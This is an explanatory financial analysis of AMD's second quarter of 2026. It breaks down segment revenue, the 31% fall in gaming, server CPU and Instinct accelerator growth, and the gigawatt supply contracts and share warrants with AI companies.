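# AMD's second quarter of 2026, when data center revenue doubled and gaming revenue fell 31%

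## What AMD reported and how its revenue is divided

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is a semiconductor company based in Santa Clara, California. It designs processors for data centers, personal computers, game consoles and industrial equipment. Its main rivals are Intel in general-purpose processors and Nvidia in graphics and AI chips. AMD (2026) reported revenue of $34.6 billion for 2025, a record at the time.

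Outside companies manufacture the chips that AMD designs. They make them on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each yield many chips, and AMD commits to large purchases in advance. AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, lists $30.3 billion in unconditional commitments as of June 27, 2026, with $17.4 billion falling in the rest of the fiscal year. The total is nearly as much as AMD's 2025 revenue, and most of it is for wafers, other components and cloud computing services.

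A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip that runs a computer's operating system and programs. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many simple calculations at the same time, which makes it suitable for drawing images and for AI. An AI accelerator is a chip for training and running AI models, and AMD's accelerators are GPUs designed for data centers. AMD also sells GPUs for gaming PCs, and it reports the revenue from the two kinds separately.

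In its August 4 release, AMD (2026) reported revenue of $11.5 billion for the quarter that ended on June 27, up 50% from a year earlier and a record at the time. AMD publishes results under standard US accounting rules (GAAP) and adjusted (non-GAAP) results that leave out items such as stock-based pay, but revenue is the same in both. Lisa Su, AMD's chair and chief executive, said in the release that AI was expanding demand for computing "across all of our markets". Data Center revenue rose 107%, but gaming revenue fell 31%, which is hard to reconcile with her statement.

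### The three segments

AMD reports revenue and operating profit separately for three parts of its business, called segments. Its annual report for 2025, the *Form 10-K*, describes the products in each.

The Data Center segment covers EPYC server CPUs, Instinct AI accelerators, and networking chips that move data between and within servers. Large cloud companies buy much of this hardware, directly or through the firms that build their servers. EPYC processors run databases, websites and ordinary business software as well as AI systems. AMD's revenue table has a single line for the whole segment, so the segment's growth does not measure demand for AI alone.

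AMD formed the Client and Gaming segment at the start of 2025 by combining two older segments. According to AMD, neither business now qualifies as a reportable segment on its own. The company still publishes revenue for each but reports operating profit only for the two combined, so outsiders can see how much revenue gaming lost but not how the decline affected its profit.

The Client business sells processors for desktop and notebook PCs, mostly under the Ryzen name. The Gaming business sells console chips and graphics cards, which reach consumers through different sales channels from each other.

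AMD calls its console chips semi-custom, meaning that it designs each chip for one customer's product, combining a CPU and a GPU to that customer's specification. These chips power Sony's PlayStation 5, Microsoft's Xbox Series S and X, and the Steam Machine, a gaming PC from the software company Valve. Some customers pay AMD engineering fees for the design work and then pay for each chip. AMD's semi-custom revenue depends on how many chips a handful of device makers order.

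AMD's Radeon graphics processors are for gaming PCs. AMD sells many of them to board manufacturers, who build them into graphics cards and sell the cards to retailers and PC builders. Nvidia leads the market for gaming PC graphics processors. AMD describes itself as the market leader in console chips.

AMD's "Gaming" category only loosely matches the chips used for gaming. The Ryzen desktop processors that many gamers buy fall under Client, as do the Ryzen Z chips in handheld devices such as the Asus ROG Xbox Ally. Gaming also includes Radeon PRO cards, which engineers and film studios use in workstations. A fall in Gaming revenue therefore reflects lower sales of certain chips and is only an indirect sign of what people spend on games.

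Embedded, the third segment, supplies chips built into equipment such as aircraft, cars, factory machines, medical devices and telecoms gear. It sells CPUs and field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure after manufacture.

### Where the growth came from

The table gives revenue from the release for the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, in millions of dollars. Both quarters had 13 weeks, so the figures need no adjustment for length.

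| Line | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Change | Change in % |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Data Center | 3,240 | 6,718 | +3,478 | +107% |
| Client | 2,499 | 3,062 | +563 | +23% |
| Gaming | 1,122 | 779 | −343 | −31% |
| Embedded | 824 | 977 | +153 | +19% |
| Total | 7,685 | 11,536 | +3,851 | +50% |

Data Center supplied $3,478 million of the $3,851 million increase in revenue, or about 90%. Client supplied about 15% and Embedded 4%, while the decline in gaming subtracted 9%. Revenue outside Data Center grew by 8%. If gaming revenue had stayed flat, the company would have grown by 55% instead of 50%.

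Data Center's share of revenue rose from 42% in the second quarter of 2025 to 58% a year later. Gaming's share fell from about 15% to 7%, a steeper drop than the 31% fall in its sales, because total revenue grew. If gaming revenue had stayed at $1,122 million and everything else had grown as it did, gaming's share would still have fallen to about 9%. Growth elsewhere therefore accounted for roughly two-thirds of gaming's loss of share, and its lower sales accounted for the other third. Embedded, the smallest line in the second quarter of 2025, was larger than gaming a year later.

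AMD also publishes changes in units and prices for Client. It shipped 34% more PC processors than a year earlier, at an average selling price (revenue divided by units sold) that was 6% lower. AMD attributed the lower average mainly to a change in mix, as notebook chips drove the growth and desktop chip sales fell. Such a change can lower the average even if no individual chip gets cheaper. The year before, by contrast, AMD (2025) had credited desktop processors for most of a 67% rise in Client revenue. Business demand also helped this year, and in AMD's *Q2 2026 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call* (2026), held with analysts after the release, Su said that sales of Ryzen PRO, the version for company computers, had grown by more than 50%. She also said AMD was planning for a weaker PC market in the second half of the year, as memory and other components became more expensive.

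Su called Embedded's 19% growth its strongest in more than three years. Part of it came from operators of very large data centers, who increasingly use embedded CPUs to run their networks. Data center construction therefore also raised revenue outside the Data Center segment, though AMD did not say by how much.

### Two ways to measure the change in gaming

A year-over-year comparison sets a quarter against the same quarter of the previous year. A sequential comparison sets it against the quarter just before. For gaming the two gave opposite signs:

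- Year over year: (779 − 1,122) ÷ 1,122 = −31%
- Sequential: (779 − 720) ÷ 720 = +8%

The year-over-year and sequential comparisons are both correct. AMD's revenue has usually been higher in the second half of the year than in the first, and a year-over-year comparison removes that seasonal pattern. A sequential comparison shows a recent change in trend sooner, but part of that change may be seasonal.

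The year-over-year change depends as much on the earlier quarter as on the later one, and gaming had a strong second quarter in 2025. AMD reported then that gaming revenue had risen 73% on higher sales of both console chips and Radeon GPUs. That percentage implies gaming revenue of about $650 million in the second quarter of 2024, so the $779 million in the same quarter of 2026 was about a fifth higher than two years earlier.

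AMD's gaming revenue was $720 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 11% from $647 million a year earlier (AMD, 2026). It rose by $59 million in the second quarter, to $779 million, but was still $343 million, or 31%, lower than in the second quarter of 2025. The decline therefore happened before the spring of 2026.

For Data Center, by contrast, the year-over-year comparison overstates growth because the second quarter of 2025 was weak. US export controls had disrupted shipments to China of the MI308, one of AMD's Instinct accelerators, and the segment's revenue had fallen to $3,240 million from $3,674 million in the first quarter of 2025. Revenue of $6,718 million in the second quarter of 2026 was 83% higher than in that first quarter. It was 16% higher than the $5,775 million reported for the first quarter of 2026.

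Data Center revenue therefore rose 107% while gaming revenue fell 31% partly because the comparison quarter was weak for Data Center and strong for gaming. I still expect any fair comparison to show Data Center growing much faster than gaming.

### Two explanations that headlines ran together

AMD wrote in its release that gaming revenue fell 31% "due to lower semi-custom revenue", and it named no other cause. In its quarterly filing, AMD wrote that the fall was "primarily due to" lower semi-custom revenue, which leaves room for other causes.

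On the call, Su attributed the 31% fall primarily to console chips, whose sales were low "at this stage of the console cycle", meaning that the current consoles are several years old. She said revenue from gaming graphics had also declined because higher component costs across the industry had contributed to higher graphics card prices and reduced demand. Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, mentioned only semi-custom revenue when she explained the year-over-year fall.

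Jake Roach's Tom's Hardware article, *AMD doubles data center revenue year over year* (2026), attributes the 31% fall in gaming revenue first to the console cycle and then to high prices. Its headline pairs the fall with Su's remark that prices "weighed on" demand, so someone who read only the headline would attribute the whole drop to gamers put off by expensive hardware. HotHardware also separates the two explanations, and TweakTown (2026) cites lower semi-custom revenue as the main reason.

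Hu said semi-custom sales rose and Radeon shipments fell from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, so the 8% sequential gain in gaming revenue came from console chips. Over the first six months of 2026, gaming revenue was 15% lower than a year earlier. AMD again attributed the decline to semi-custom chips, this time partly offset by higher Radeon sales. Radeon revenue was down from a year earlier in the second quarter, so it must have risen by a larger amount in the first. The weakness in graphics cards was therefore new in the second quarter, while console chip sales had already been below their year-earlier level in the first.

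AMD does not publish the split between console chips and graphics cards, but its quarterly filing gives a rough indication. Custom products and development services, for which AMD books revenue as the work proceeds, made up about 4% of company revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or around $460 million, down from 12%, or around $920 million, a year earlier. This category can't match console chips exactly, because its $460 million drop is larger than the $343 million drop in the entire Gaming business, and graphics card revenue also fell. It probably includes custom work for other customers. Still, because custom revenue fell by about half, graphics cards seem unlikely to be the main source of the Gaming decline.

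## Why server processor sales grew by more than 70%

EPYC processors accounted for a little under half of the increase in Data Center revenue. S&P Global (2026), using figures from its Visible Alpha service, puts server revenue at $3.9 billion, up 73.1% from a year earlier. That is an increase of about $1.65 billion, while revenue for the whole segment rose by $3.48 billion.

Su gave growth rates on the August call but no dollar figure. She said that sales to cloud companies and enterprises (other companies and institutions that run their own servers) had each grown by more than 70%, and that server CPU revenue had set a record for the fifth quarter in a row. The first of those records came in the second quarter of 2025, so sales grew by more than 70% from what was then AMD's best quarter for servers. The export controls that weakened the year-earlier Data Center figure did not affect EPYC.

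### What a CPU does in an AI data center

On the first-quarter call, Su divided the work of server CPUs into three kinds (AMD, 2026). The oldest is general-purpose computing. Another is acting as a head node, which manages a group of accelerators by taking in requests, preparing the data and handing the work to the GPUs. The newest is work that comes from AI agents.

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps instead of only answering in text. The model runs on accelerators, but the programs it calls mostly run on CPUs, often in an isolated environment (a sandbox) where a faulty command can't damage other systems.

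Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair the checkout page of an online shop, where an automatic test keeps failing. The work might go like this:

1. A general-purpose server receives the request, checks the programmer's account and fetches the project's files from storage. This is CPU work.
2. The head node's CPU converts the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and puts the request in a queue with those of other users.
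3. The accelerators run the model, which produces a command to run the failing test.
4. A CPU in a sandbox server copies the code, installs the software it depends on and runs the test. The accelerators have nothing to do for this programmer in the meantime and can serve someone else.
5. The error message goes back through the head node to the accelerators, and the model produces a change to the code.
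6. The sandbox server applies the change and runs the tests again. If one fails, steps 5 and 6 repeat.
7. A general-purpose server saves the corrected files and notifies the programmer.

A chatbot that only explained the error would need the first three steps and a reply. An agent that tries ten corrections uses the sandbox more than ten times. The CPU's share of the total time depends on the job, because a long set of tests can run in a sandbox for many minutes, while opening a file takes a moment.

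Su said that data centers used to install one CPU for every four or eight GPUs, mainly as head nodes, and that the ratio was moving closer to one to one. With enough agents, she said, there could be more CPUs than GPUs, though she called the ratio "very hard to call exactly". She also expected most of this demand to come on top of spending on accelerators. Tan similarly said in Intel's *Comments from CEO Lip-Bu Tan and CFO Dave Zinsner* (2026) that agents increase the number of general-purpose CPUs that data centers need. Both companies sell CPUs and have an interest in the argument, but the mechanism is sound, because the compilers, databases and web browsers that agents use are mostly written for CPUs.

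### Which processors AMD sold

The quarter's growth came from two generations of EPYC processors that were already on the market. Su said customers expanded their use of both Turin, the fifth generation, and Genoa, the fourth. Cloud companies rent out computing in standard packages called instance types, and Turin powered nearly a third of the more than 1,600 types that used EPYC. Server makers such as Dell, HPE and Lenovo offered enterprises more than 230 Turin systems. Su listed large orders from banks, manufacturers, telecoms companies and retailers.

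Venice, the sixth generation of EPYC, contributed little or nothing to the quarter's growth. AMD listed its introduction among the recent highlights in its August release, and Su said it was in production, with the first large cloud deployments due later in the year. Venice uses a new processor core, Zen 6, and a 2-nanometer manufacturing process. AMD says its performance per watt is more than twice that of the leading processors that use x86, the instruction set AMD's and Intel's CPUs share. Su said demand for Venice was stronger than for any earlier EPYC generation. That demand would affect sales in later quarters, including the second half of 2026, when she forecast that server revenue would grow by more than 80%.

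### How much came from units and how much from price

Joshua Buchalter, an analyst at TD Cowen, asked Su how much of its server growth AMD expected to come from selling more units and how much from higher prices. According to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), she answered that both units and average selling price had grown by double digits in the second quarter, and that units had grown more. She gave no exact figures, but her answer limits what they could be.

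Growth in units and growth in price multiply. If server revenue rose by exactly 70%, then

(1 + unit growth) × (1 + price growth) = 1.70

The smallest double-digit increase is 10%. If the average price rose by 10%, units rose by 1.70 ÷ 1.10 − 1, or about 55%. At the other extreme, units and price each rose by √1.70 − 1, or about 30%. Units therefore rose by about 30% to 55%, and the average price by 10% to 30%.

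The calculation assumes growth of exactly 70%, but Su said it was "more than" 70%. With S&P Global's figure of 73.1%, the range for unit growth becomes 32% to 57%, and the upper limit for the price increase becomes 32%.

CRN's *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (2026) reports figures from Mercury Research, a firm that tracks processor shipments. AMD's share of x86 server processors, measured in units, rose by 7.3 percentage points in a year to 34.5%, while total shipments grew by nearly 20%. If AMD and Intel together shipped 100 server processors in the second quarter of 2025 and 120 a year later, AMD's shipments rose from 27.2 to 41.4, or by about 52%. For revenue to grow by 70%, the average price would then have to rise by about 12%. This fits Su's account and puts unit growth near the top of the possible range.

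The same method works for the first quarter. TweakTown's *AMD hits an all-time high x86 CPU market share record* (2026) gives AMD's share as 33.2%, up from 27.2%, in a market that had grown by more than 10%, so AMD's units were up by about a third. Su said server revenue grew by more than 50% that quarter, which again leaves a price increase of around 12%. Revenue growth sped up between the two quarters because AMD shipped more processors, and price seems to have contributed little. These estimates use rounded figures and could easily be off by a few points.

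As with PC processors, the average price depends partly on which models customers buy. Hu said on the first-quarter call that the average was rising because each new generation has more cores, the units within a CPU that each run their own stream of instructions. Customers who move to a larger processor pay more and get more computing. AMD had also raised some prices. Su said costs had gone up and AMD was "sharing some of that" with customers, but that its goal was to ship a lot more units.

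### Supply set the limit

AMD could probably have sold more server processors. Asked in August whether supply was holding the server business back, Su said the supply chain was tight and had been throughout the first half of the year because much of the demand was "unforecasted".

To make more EPYC processors, AMD needs more wafers, more substrates and more back-end capacity, meaning plants that cut the wafers into dies (single pieces of silicon), mount the dies in packages and test the results. A substrate is a small layered board in each package that carries power and signals between the silicon and the rest of the server. AMD can ship only as many processors as the scarcest of these inputs allows.

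Su said that AMD began working with suppliers on all of these as soon as it saw server demand rise sharply, and that it had been adding supply through the year. Because customers wanted more processors than AMD could deliver, the sales growth of more than 70% reflects how fast AMD could expand its deliveries, and demand may have grown faster. Su said the added supply was one reason AMD could raise its server forecast for the second half.

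Joe Moore of Morgan Stanley asked whether the move to a 2-nanometer process would help, since 3-nanometer capacity was scarce. Su replied that new capacity on a new process is always difficult. AMD is partly protected because it builds its processors from several small dies, called chiplets, and so needs fewer wafers from the newest process.

Memory, which AMD does not make, is a further constraint. A server processor is useless without it, and Su said in the spring that AMD was coordinating with memory makers and customers so that every CPU or GPU it shipped would have the memory it needed. AMD warns in its quarterly filing that the memory shortage could make data centers more expensive to build and so delay or reduce orders, but it does not report that the shortage has already reduced its server sales.

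### Intel grew almost as fast by a different route

Intel sells the same kind of processor to many of the same customers, so its results for the same quarter are a useful check. Intel (2026) reported revenue of $6,262 million for its Data Center and AI segment, up 59% from $3,939 million a year earlier. AMD's Data Center segment had been smaller than Intel's a year earlier and was now larger, at $6,718 million. But AMD's figure includes a large accelerator business, so the two segments are a poor measure of CPU sales.

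In its filing, Intel reported revenue of $951 million from products other than servers, up by $304 million. Subtracting that for a closer comparison with AMD leaves server revenue of about $5.3 billion, up 61% from about $3.3 billion. Intel was still well ahead of AMD in server CPUs.

| | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Server revenue, Q2 2026 | about $3.9 billion (S&P Global) | about $5.3 billion |
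| Change in server revenue | more than 70% | about 61% |
| Change in units | 30% to 55%, probably about 50% | 9% |
| Change in average price | 10% to 30%, probably about 12% | 48% |

AMD grew mainly by shipping more processors, whereas Intel grew mainly because its average price rose by almost half. Intel attributed most of that rise to customers choosing more expensive models and a smaller part to price increases. It also said that demand had exceeded supply, and it blamed its own factories for the server shortage. Intel makes most of its chips itself, while AMD buys its wafers from outside companies, which expanded faster than Intel's factories this quarter. Tan described the shortages of advanced wafers, memory and substrates as among the most severe in the industry's history. Intel expected the constraints to last into 2027, while Su expected AMD's server supply to improve that year.

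Mercury's shares imply that Intel's server units rose by about 8%, close to the 9% that Intel reported. This is good evidence that the estimate for AMD is about right too. Jon Peddie Research (2026), which makes its own estimates, found that the server CPU market grew by 22% in a year, slightly above Mercury's estimate.

AMD's share depends on which chips count as server processors. Intel includes CPUs for networking and storage equipment in its data center business, but AMD reports similar chips in its Embedded segment. Counting only EPYC and Intel's main Xeon line, AMD's share is 46.4% instead of 34.5%, according to Mercury's president, Dean McCarron, quoted in *AMD Hits Record x86 Market Share To Cut Into Intel's Chip Lead* (Lilly, 2026). The higher figure is the better guide to competition for ordinary servers. Both figures exclude processors based on Arm, a rival instruction set, so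 AMD's share of all server CPUs is lower than either. Amazon's cloud business designs its own Arm chips, and Nvidia sells one called Vera.

AMD gained much less ground on Intel in revenue than in units. Dividing S&P Global's $3.9 billion figure for AMD by the two companies' combined server revenue gives AMD a share of about 42%, compared with 41% a year earlier. For the first quarter, HotHardware's *AMD EPYC Server Revenue Share Hits Record 46.2%* reports a rise of nearly seven points in a year, also from Mercury's data. The two calculations may define the market differently, but Intel's higher average price seems to have offset much of its loss in unit share in the second quarter.

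### Did AI agents drive the quarter?

In August, Wells Fargo analyst Aaron Rakers asked Su how large each of the three kinds of CPU work was. She gave no sizes, but said agent sandboxes were the fastest-growing part of the server CPU market and also "the smallest piece today." She expected them to be the largest part by 2030.

That makes it hard to attribute most of this quarter's growth to agents. If AMD's server revenue was 100 in the second quarter of 2025, it was 170 a year later. Even if sandbox sales started from nothing, they would have had to reach 35, or about 21% of server sales, to account for half of the increase. The smallest of three parts can be that large, but a share well below 21% seems more likely, because general-purpose servers had a long head start in the market she was describing, and in the spring she had spoken of "emerging" agent applications. If sandboxes made up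 10% of AMD's server sales, they could have accounted for at most 17 of the 70 points, or about a quarter of the growth.

Market growth and higher prices account for about half of the increase in AMD's server revenue. If AMD had only kept its share of units, its shipments would have grown with the market by about 20%, and with a 12% higher average price its server revenue would have risen by about 34%. The rest of the increase came from AMD's larger share. AI may have contributed to that gain too, by adding to the demand that Intel could not meet, but this effect is less direct than the extra server work created by AI agents.

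Agents also create work outside the sandbox. In the checkout example, they used general-purpose servers for files and accounts, and a head node for every call to the model. Su said in the spring that AI in this broader sense was the main driver of first-quarter growth in cloud sales. AI is also a reasonable explanation for the growth in cloud sales in the second quarter. It is a less obvious explanation for enterprise sales, which also grew by more than 70%. Su attributed that growth to EPYC's performance and the cost of buying and running the servers.

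## AI accelerators and the contracts behind them

Most of the remaining growth in Data Center revenue came from Instinct accelerators. On AMD's August call, Su said data center AI revenue had more than doubled in a year because of strong demand for Instinct, but she gave no dollar figure.

### What Instinct does and why its memory matters

AI companies use accelerators for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by running large amounts of data through it. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. AMD sells Instinct GPUs for both and also makes versions for scientific supercomputers.

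In its August release, AMD promoted the computing power, memory capacity and bandwidth of its new MI400 series of accelerators. Bandwidth is the rate at which a processor can read its memory. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. HBM is expensive, and a factory that makes more of it can make less ordinary memory.

Memory capacity matters for inference because a model's parameters have to be in the accelerators' memory while the model runs. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 400 gigabytes. The MI355X, AMD's main accelerator in the quarter, has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so two of them can hold the model with 176 gigabytes to spare. A customer using GPUs with half as much memory needs three, with only 32 gigabytes left over.

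The spare memory holds working data for each conversation in progress. If a conversation takes 2 gigabytes, the two larger GPUs can serve 88 at once and the three smaller ones can serve 16. A fourth small GPU would eliminate the difference, but the customer would have to buy, power and connect four processors instead of two, which only makes sense if the extra computing is useful too. Memory bandwidth also matters, because a GPU has to read some or all of the parameters again for every token it produces, so low bandwidth slows its answers.

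Memory is also a selling point that does not depend on software, where Nvidia has an advantage. AMD warns in its quarterly filing that Nvidia uses its proprietary software to influence customers. AMD's alternative is ROCm, which lets programs run on Instinct. Su said more than three million AI models now ran on AMD hardware without modification, and developers could use coding agents to adapt programs to Instinct. If agents make that work easy, Nvidia's software advantage should shrink.

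### Who bought the MI350 series

AMD's accelerator growth came from the MI350 series, which includes the MI355X. AMD's 2026 letter to shareholders dates the launch to June 2025, the last month of the comparison quarter, so the series contributed little to that quarter's revenue.

Su said that leading AI companies were using the MI355X for a growing range of training and inference, and that cloud companies had made MI350 GPUs more widely available. AMD does not publish sales by customer, but its announcements name some customers. When it announced a contract with Meta, the owner of Facebook, AMD (2026) said that Meta had already installed large numbers of MI300 and MI350 GPUs. AMD (2025) said that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had worked with it on both generations. Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* reports that a July 2026 announcement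 first confirmed that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was using the MI355X. In its letter, AMD claims that eight of the world's top ten AI companies use Instinct for production work, but it does not list them.

Growth was faster than in the first quarter of 2026. Su described that quarter's increase on AMD's call as a "significant double-digit percentage", which means it was below 100%. Some of the acceleration came from comparison with a weaker year-earlier quarter.

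### How export controls lowered the comparison

AMD designed the MI308 for Chinese customers so that it would comply with earlier US limits on chip exports, but in April 2025 the US government began to require a license for it as well. That August, Su told analysts that AI revenue had fallen from a year earlier, partly because the restrictions had "effectively eliminated" MI308 sales to China (SiliconANGLE, 2025). She also attributed the decline to the start of AMD's move to its next generation of accelerators.

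The roughly $800 million that SiliconANGLE reported as lost sales was AMD's charge for unsold inventory and related costs. The segment's results give a rough minimum for the effect on revenue. Data Center revenue fell by $434 million between the first and second quarters of 2025 despite record server processor sales, so revenue from the rest of the segment must have fallen by more than that. The export controls probably caused much of this drop, although the change of generation may have contributed.

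AMD later obtained licenses to sell to certain customers in China and resumed MI308 shipments at the end of its 2025 fiscal year. According to Quiver Quantitative, AMD's forecast for the first quarter of 2026 included about $100 million of these sales, which would have been less than 2% of that quarter's Data Center revenue. AMD's August release doesn't give a figure for these sales in the second quarter.

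In February 2026 the US government also licensed some exports of the MI325, another Instinct GPU. These chips have to pass through the United States for inspection, where they incur a 25% tariff. AMD did not yet know whether China would let them in. Sales to China had resumed, but they were probably too small to explain much of the growth.

### Estimating the split between accelerators and CPUs

AMD's quarterly filing lists EPYC processors and MI350 GPUs as the main drivers of Data Center growth but doesn't give an amount for either. A reader can still work out a range from the growth rate Su gave for server CPUs.

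Suppose that CPUs brought in $2.4 billion of the $3.24 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and then grew by exactly 70%:

- CPUs in 2026: 2.40 × 1.70 = $4.08 billion
- Everything else in 2025: 3.24 − 2.40 = $0.84 billion
- Everything else in 2026: 6.72 − 4.08 = $2.64 billion

Everything else would have roughly tripled. The $2.4 billion is illustrative, so the table repeats the calculation with another illustrative figure, $2.0 billion, and with S&P Global's estimate of server revenue. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

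| Starting point | CPUs, Q2 2025 | CPUs, Q2 2026 | Everything else, Q2 2025 | Everything else, Q2 2026 | Multiple |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Illustration A | 2.40 | 4.08 | 0.84 | 2.64 | 3.1 |
| Illustration B | 2.00 | 3.40 | 1.24 | 3.32 | 2.7 |
| S&P Global estimate | 2.25 | 3.90 | 0.99 | 2.82 | 2.9 |

The result does not depend much on the starting point. Data center revenue from products other than CPUs roughly tripled and supplied between 52% and 60% of the segment's increase. Most of it came from accelerators, but it also includes networking chips and FPGAs, so Instinct revenue was somewhat lower than the table's figures. Su said accelerator revenue "more than doubled", which is compatible with a tripling, but AMD would probably have said so if it had tripled. If it grew less than that, either the other non-CPU products more than tripled or CPU revenue grew by more than 70%.

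Much of the tripling reflects the weak quarter in 2025. On S&P Global's figures, adding back the $434 million drop gives a minimum of about $1.4 billion for the first quarter of 2025, before the new controls. The increase from that level to $2.8 billion is a doubling in five quarters, and both illustrations also give a factor of about two. That is still fast growth, and it is a better guide to the underlying trend than a tripling in one year.

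Nvidia reported data center revenue of about $62 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2026. That was roughly nine times the revenue of AMD's whole Data Center segment in the quarter that ended in June, and more than twenty times AMD's revenue from accelerators alone. AMD could double its accelerator sales again without taking much of the market from Nvidia. Nvidia's total also includes networking equipment, but the company was growing quickly, so the gap in dollars was probably wider by the summer.

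### Helios and the move to whole racks

AMD's next accelerators are the MI450 series, which includes the MI455X. AMD has designed Helios, a complete server rack (a tall cabinet of data center equipment) that combines MI450 GPUs with Venice CPUs, AMD's Pensando networking chips and its ROCm software. The largest models need many GPUs working together, so speed depends on the connections between the chips as well as on the chips themselves.

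According to Su, Helios delivers up to 15% more output than the competition at the same rack power, and up to 30% more tokens per dollar. These are AMD's best cases, so customers running their own models may see smaller gains.

AMD designs Helios racks, licenses the design to customers and their manufacturers, and supplies certain components, but it does not build or sell finished racks. It acquired the design expertise in March 2025 by buying ZT Systems, a maker of servers for large cloud companies. AMD kept the design staff and sold the factories to the manufacturer Sanmina that October. As a result, AMD's revenue from a Helios rack is the price of its own chips, and the manufacturer receives the charge for building the rack.

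Helios contributed no sales to the second quarter. Su said in August that it was in production and would start shipping later in the third quarter, with volumes rising through the fourth quarter and into 2027. AMD's large announced contracts are mainly for Helios and MI450 GPUs, so they do little to explain why Data Center revenue doubled and matter much more for later quarters.

### What a gigawatt contract commits each side to

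The contracts measure GPUs by the power the equipment draws, in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Power is a convenient unit because its supply often limits how much computing a data center can hold, and because a multi-year contract will cover chips whose specifications AMD has not settled yet.

| Customer | Announced | Size | Start of deployment | Equity |
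|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 gigawatts | Second half of 2026 | AMD gave OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million shares |
| Meta | February 2026 | Up to 6 gigawatts | Shipments from the second half of 2026 | AMD gave Meta a warrant for up to 160 million shares |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Up to 2 gigawatts | First half of 2027 | AMD committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic |
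| Microsoft | By August 2026 | Not published | Not published | None announced |

The sizes in the table are larger than the firm orders. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice of major events filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a binding commitment from OpenAI for the first gigawatt of MI450 GPUs. OpenAI can buy them itself or through approved third parties, which could include a cloud company that rents the computing to OpenAI. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026) describes the same arrangement for Meta, also with one binding gigawatt. In its later quarterly filing, AMD wrote that each customer "intends to deploy" up to six gigawatts. The other ten of the twelve gigawatts are therefore planned but not binding, though the customers have an incentive to buy them.

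Meta's first gigawatt will use a custom GPU based on the MI450 design and suited to Meta's models. A custom chip makes the two companies more dependent on each other, since AMD would have trouble selling it to anyone else and Meta would have to change its plans to switch suppliers. The two companies also developed the Helios rack design together.

The agreement with Anthropic is less definite. AMD announced that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts, starting in the first half of 2027, but did not describe any part of this as a binding purchase. The two companies will also use Claude to improve ROCm and adapt programs to Instinct GPUs. Microsoft will install Helios in its Azure cloud to run advanced models for itself and its customers, but the companies have not published the amount of power.

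AMD's executives estimate that each gigawatt would bring in "double-digit billions" of dollars in revenue, or at least $10 billion. The two binding gigawatts would then be worth at least $20 billion, more than half of AMD's entire revenue in 2025. All fourteen would be worth at least $140 billion, spread over several years. When the OpenAI contract was new, Hu expected "tens of billions of dollars in revenue" from the whole agreement. That is consistent with the later estimate, which implies at least $60 billion for the contract's six gigawatts. All these figures are revenue before the costs of wafers, memory and everything else that goes into the products.

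Either AMD or its customers could still fall short of the headline amount. AMD has to produce enough GPUs, and it warns in its list of risks that some AI customers may be unable to secure data center space, energy or capital. It also depends on a small number of customers for a substantial part of its business, so a delay at one of them could affect a whole quarter.

### How the share warrants work

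A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. OpenAI and Meta can each buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent apiece, or $1.6 million for the full amount, which is almost nothing. The shares are in effect a reward for buying GPUs. OpenAI receives its reward in stages, called tranches:

1. OpenAI, an affiliate or an approved third party takes delivery of the first gigawatt of MI450 GPUs. That meets the purchase condition for the first tranche. Later tranches need more purchases, up to a total of 6 gigawatts.
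2. AMD's share price reaches the target for that tranche. The targets rise to $600 for the last one, and AMD's shares must also meet separate performance thresholds.
3. The tranche vests, meaning that OpenAI has earned it. OpenAI still cannot collect the shares until it meets further technical and commercial conditions.
4. OpenAI pays one cent per share, or gives up a few shares to cover the cost. At a market price of $600, it could exchange rights over a million shares for 999,983 shares and pay no cash.
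5. OpenAI loses any shares that it cannot yet collect on October 5, 2030. It loses them earlier if AMD ends the supply agreement because OpenAI has broken it.

Meta's warrant works much the same way. The first tranche vests when AMD ships the first gigawatt, the final share price target is also $600, and the warrant expires on February 23, 2031. AMD's description of it includes no performance thresholds besides the price targets.

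No tranche of either warrant had vested by June 27, 2026, and AMD reported that the warrants had no effect on its results for the quarter. Their eventual cost could be large. AMD has not published the number of shares in each tranche, but if OpenAI's shares were split equally by gigawatt, each gigawatt would account for about 26.7 million. At $600 a share, those would be worth $16 billion, more than the $10 billion minimum AMD expects to earn from a gigawatt.

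Existing shareholders would bear that cost by owning a smaller part of the company. AMD had 1.62 billion shares outstanding when it announced the OpenAI contract, according to RTÉ, so 160 million was about 10% of the total. If OpenAI and Meta both received all their shares, they would together own about 16% of the enlarged company. OpenAI's last tranche becomes available only at a share price of $600, and RTÉ's figures imply a price of about $165 just before the announcement. Existing shares would by then be worth more than three and a half times as much, so shareholders would face the full dilution only after a large gain. It would be hard to tell whether the contracts had caused that gain.

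### Are the deals circular?

Critics call a deal circular when a supplier gives a customer money or shares and the customer then buys the supplier's products. The sales are real, but they may overstate how much customers would have bought with their own funds. Arkolith's *AMD's Anthropic Deal Turns MI450 Into a 2 GW Test* asks whether the companies that most need demand for AI infrastructure are also financing that demand.

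The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements raise this concern in different ways. AMD may pay Anthropic up to $5 billion in cash for a stake in the company, and Anthropic is due to buy AMD's GPUs. As Tom's Hardware pointed out, the equity goes the other way in the OpenAI deal. OpenAI receives AMD shares, which it could sell to pay for more GPUs. The warrant describes the shares as a "material inducement" for OpenAI to sign the supply agreement, which supports the view that AMD paid to win the order.

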